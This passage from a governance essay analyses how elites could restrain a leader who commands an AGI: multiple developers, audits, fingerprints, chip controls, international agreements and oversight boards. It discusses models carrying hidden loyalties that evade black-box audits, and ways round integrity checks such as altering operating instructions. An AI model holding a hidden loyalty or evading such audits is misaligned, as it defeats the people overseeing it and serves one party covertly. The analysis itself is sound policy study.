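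The leader would accept several developers much more readily, because competition gives him better models and keeps any one project head from becoming indispensable. Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from more than one independent project, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's systems doesn't affect all of the army's AI. It warns that this fails if the companies all rely on AI from the same project. That is a real possibility in an industry where developers copy so much from each other through distillation.

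Rival developers might well discover a hidden loyalty in one another's models. They would be a much weaker check on an open order from Xi, because a regulator can send it to every company on the same day. Companies might use their leverage to delay complying, but a ruler needs only one capable model that obeys him.

Hidden loyalties are also hard for independent auditors to find. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that auditors who could only question a model rarely detected a hidden loyalty unless they already knew whom the model served, and often missed it even then.

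Auditors can more easily check that nobody has changed a model since they examined it. They calculate a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model's parameters, and leave copies of the code with several bodies. If the army's copy later didn't match the running model, the army would know that someone had retrained or replaced the model. The fingerprint would still match if Xi's office had edited the operating instructions or the legal database, so auditors would need to check those separately. It also wouldn't reveal whether anyone had a private copy of the model.

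To limit Xi's use of the system, his colleagues would need an auditor who reported to them, and China's existing testing institutes don't have that independence from him. Xi would welcome an audit that checked the system for hidden loyalties to other people, with the results reported to him.

Forethought also proposes that the system alert independent people when someone asks it for help with a coup. They would learn of the request within seconds. But the alert would work only if the leader's office couldn't cut the connection and the people receiving it had the power to respond.

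### Foreign chips and international agreements

Foreign governments are the only potential enforcers Xi can't dismiss or arrest. The US government has some influence because Chinese companies still train their best models largely on Nvidia chips. If it learned that Xi was using an AGI to purge his colleagues, it could cut off the supply, which would slow the next model but wouldn't stop the existing one. American officials might notice a huge training run in a foreign data centre, but they would be unlikely to notice a request for the AGI to read a minister's messages.

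Chips that needed a new licence every few weeks would allow a faster response. But they would also let China's main rival shut them off, and Xi wants an independent supply of hardware, so he would have a strong reason to refuse them.

Gulf rulers have fewer alternatives and might accept such chips. Washington would then have to decide that the balance of power within a ruling family was worth a dispute with a friendly government.

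Beijing has a better reason to consider an international agreement, because it would bind the Americans too. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume that the winner of a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at nearly every intellectual task, would gain a decisive military advantage. They argue that such a race would then risk a preemptive attack by a frightened rival, loss of control of the system, and an extreme concentration of power inside the winning country.

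They call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if the other does, but will race if it expects the other to race. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government gets 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. If *p* is the chance that the other side holds back, then holding back is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Holding back is better when *p* is above two-thirds. In this example, if inspections raised each side's confidence that the other would hold back from 50 to 80 per cent, both governments would switch from racing to holding back.

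Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could verify such an agreement because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and be separate from the ordinary economy. An AGI project would be less distinct. A country could build one from models that its companies also sell to factories and banks, so inspectors would find it hard to tell where the project began.

An agreement would also limit what a state builds more than how its leader uses it. Xi could comply fully and still use a permitted model against the Politburo. But by delaying the most capable systems, the agreement could give his colleagues longer to act while he still needed people. Inspectors looking for large data centres might find a secret training run, but they would be much less likely to find the few dozen chips needed to run a private copy.

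### Government-led projects in democracies

Most detailed proposals for limiting a national project are about the United States. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes a scenario in which the US government has taken direct control of AGI development. It proposes that Congress create a board of technical experts with the legal power to approve or block important decisions, such as training a new model or giving a system wider permissions. Internal auditors would examine how the project managed risk, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage.

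Engineers as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. Engineers could also raise safety concerns anonymously through a representative, and the project would have to resolve them instead of just recording them. For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to send intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average delivery time from nine and a half hours to under an hour.

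The proposal deals mainly with AI that escapes control, but it would also have the project prepare for an attempted power grab from inside. Warnings would go to the board and to nominated officials in the executive branch. This reporting system would be weak if the president were behind the attempt, because his own subordinates would be among the first to hear.

Forethought suggests that the legislature approve the appointment and removal of the project's leaders, and that courts, congressional committees and ideally allied countries oversee the work. It would rather avoid a single project, because that would make the government dependent on one supplier whose systems nobody else had the expertise to check.

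An American president could get around some of these safeguards with methods that would also work on the five keys. In 2025 Donald Trump dismissed members of federal boards whom Congress had protected from removal, and the Supreme Court let some of the dismissals stand while the lawsuits continued. A president could dismiss the members of a board overseeing AGI in the same way.

A president also has some power over what a law-following system would obey. O'Keefe and colleagues note that he can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, and they leave open whether Congress could require AI agents to refuse to follow them. Davidson told Filan that current law might allow the army to program its robots to obey the president alone.

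The institutions that could limit a leader could themselves weaken. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) describe liberty as a balance between a state strong enough to govern and a society strong enough to restrain it. They argue that AGI could upset this balance by giving the state far greater powers of surveillance, or by strengthening private groups until the state could no longer govern them. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race to build AGI encourages governments to work quickly and in secret, without public input.

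Americans are still much more likely to notice a breach. A dismissed board member can talk to journalists, a judge can order the government to produce documents, and the opposition has its own reasons to investigate. Punishing a president in time would be harder, because lawsuits often take months and the next election may be years away, while an AGI could carry out an order in an afternoon. A safeguard in the system or its hardware would therefore matter in the United States too, though Americans would have more ways to keep it in place.

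| Mechanism | Does it depend on independent courts, a legislature or elections? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Joint authorisation | No | Keyholders whom the leader can't quickly replace, and control of every copy |
| Split custody | No | Armed services that would not conspire together |
| Party rules above the leader | No | A party body that can interpret and change the rules without him |
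| Refusal of unlawful orders | Yes | Protection against retraining |
| Access for several elite bodies | Partly, because an elected opposition is hard to exclude | Separate computers and equally good models |
| Several developers | Partly, because courts can protect a company that refuses | Models that don't share a common source |
| Independent audit | Mostly, unless rival elites can protect the auditor | Access to training data and operating instructions |
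| Foreign control of chips | No | A foreign government that cares how the leader uses the system |
| International agreement | No | Inspectors, and a rival whom the leader fears |

Chinese elites could adopt joint authorisation, split custody and several developers without first creating an independent court. Xi also has selfish reasons to accept all three, because they would protect him from generals and project heads. His colleagues would do best to insist that the keys control the hardware and that a key stops working if its holder is arrested. Without those two conditions, Xi could agree to five keys and give up almost no power.
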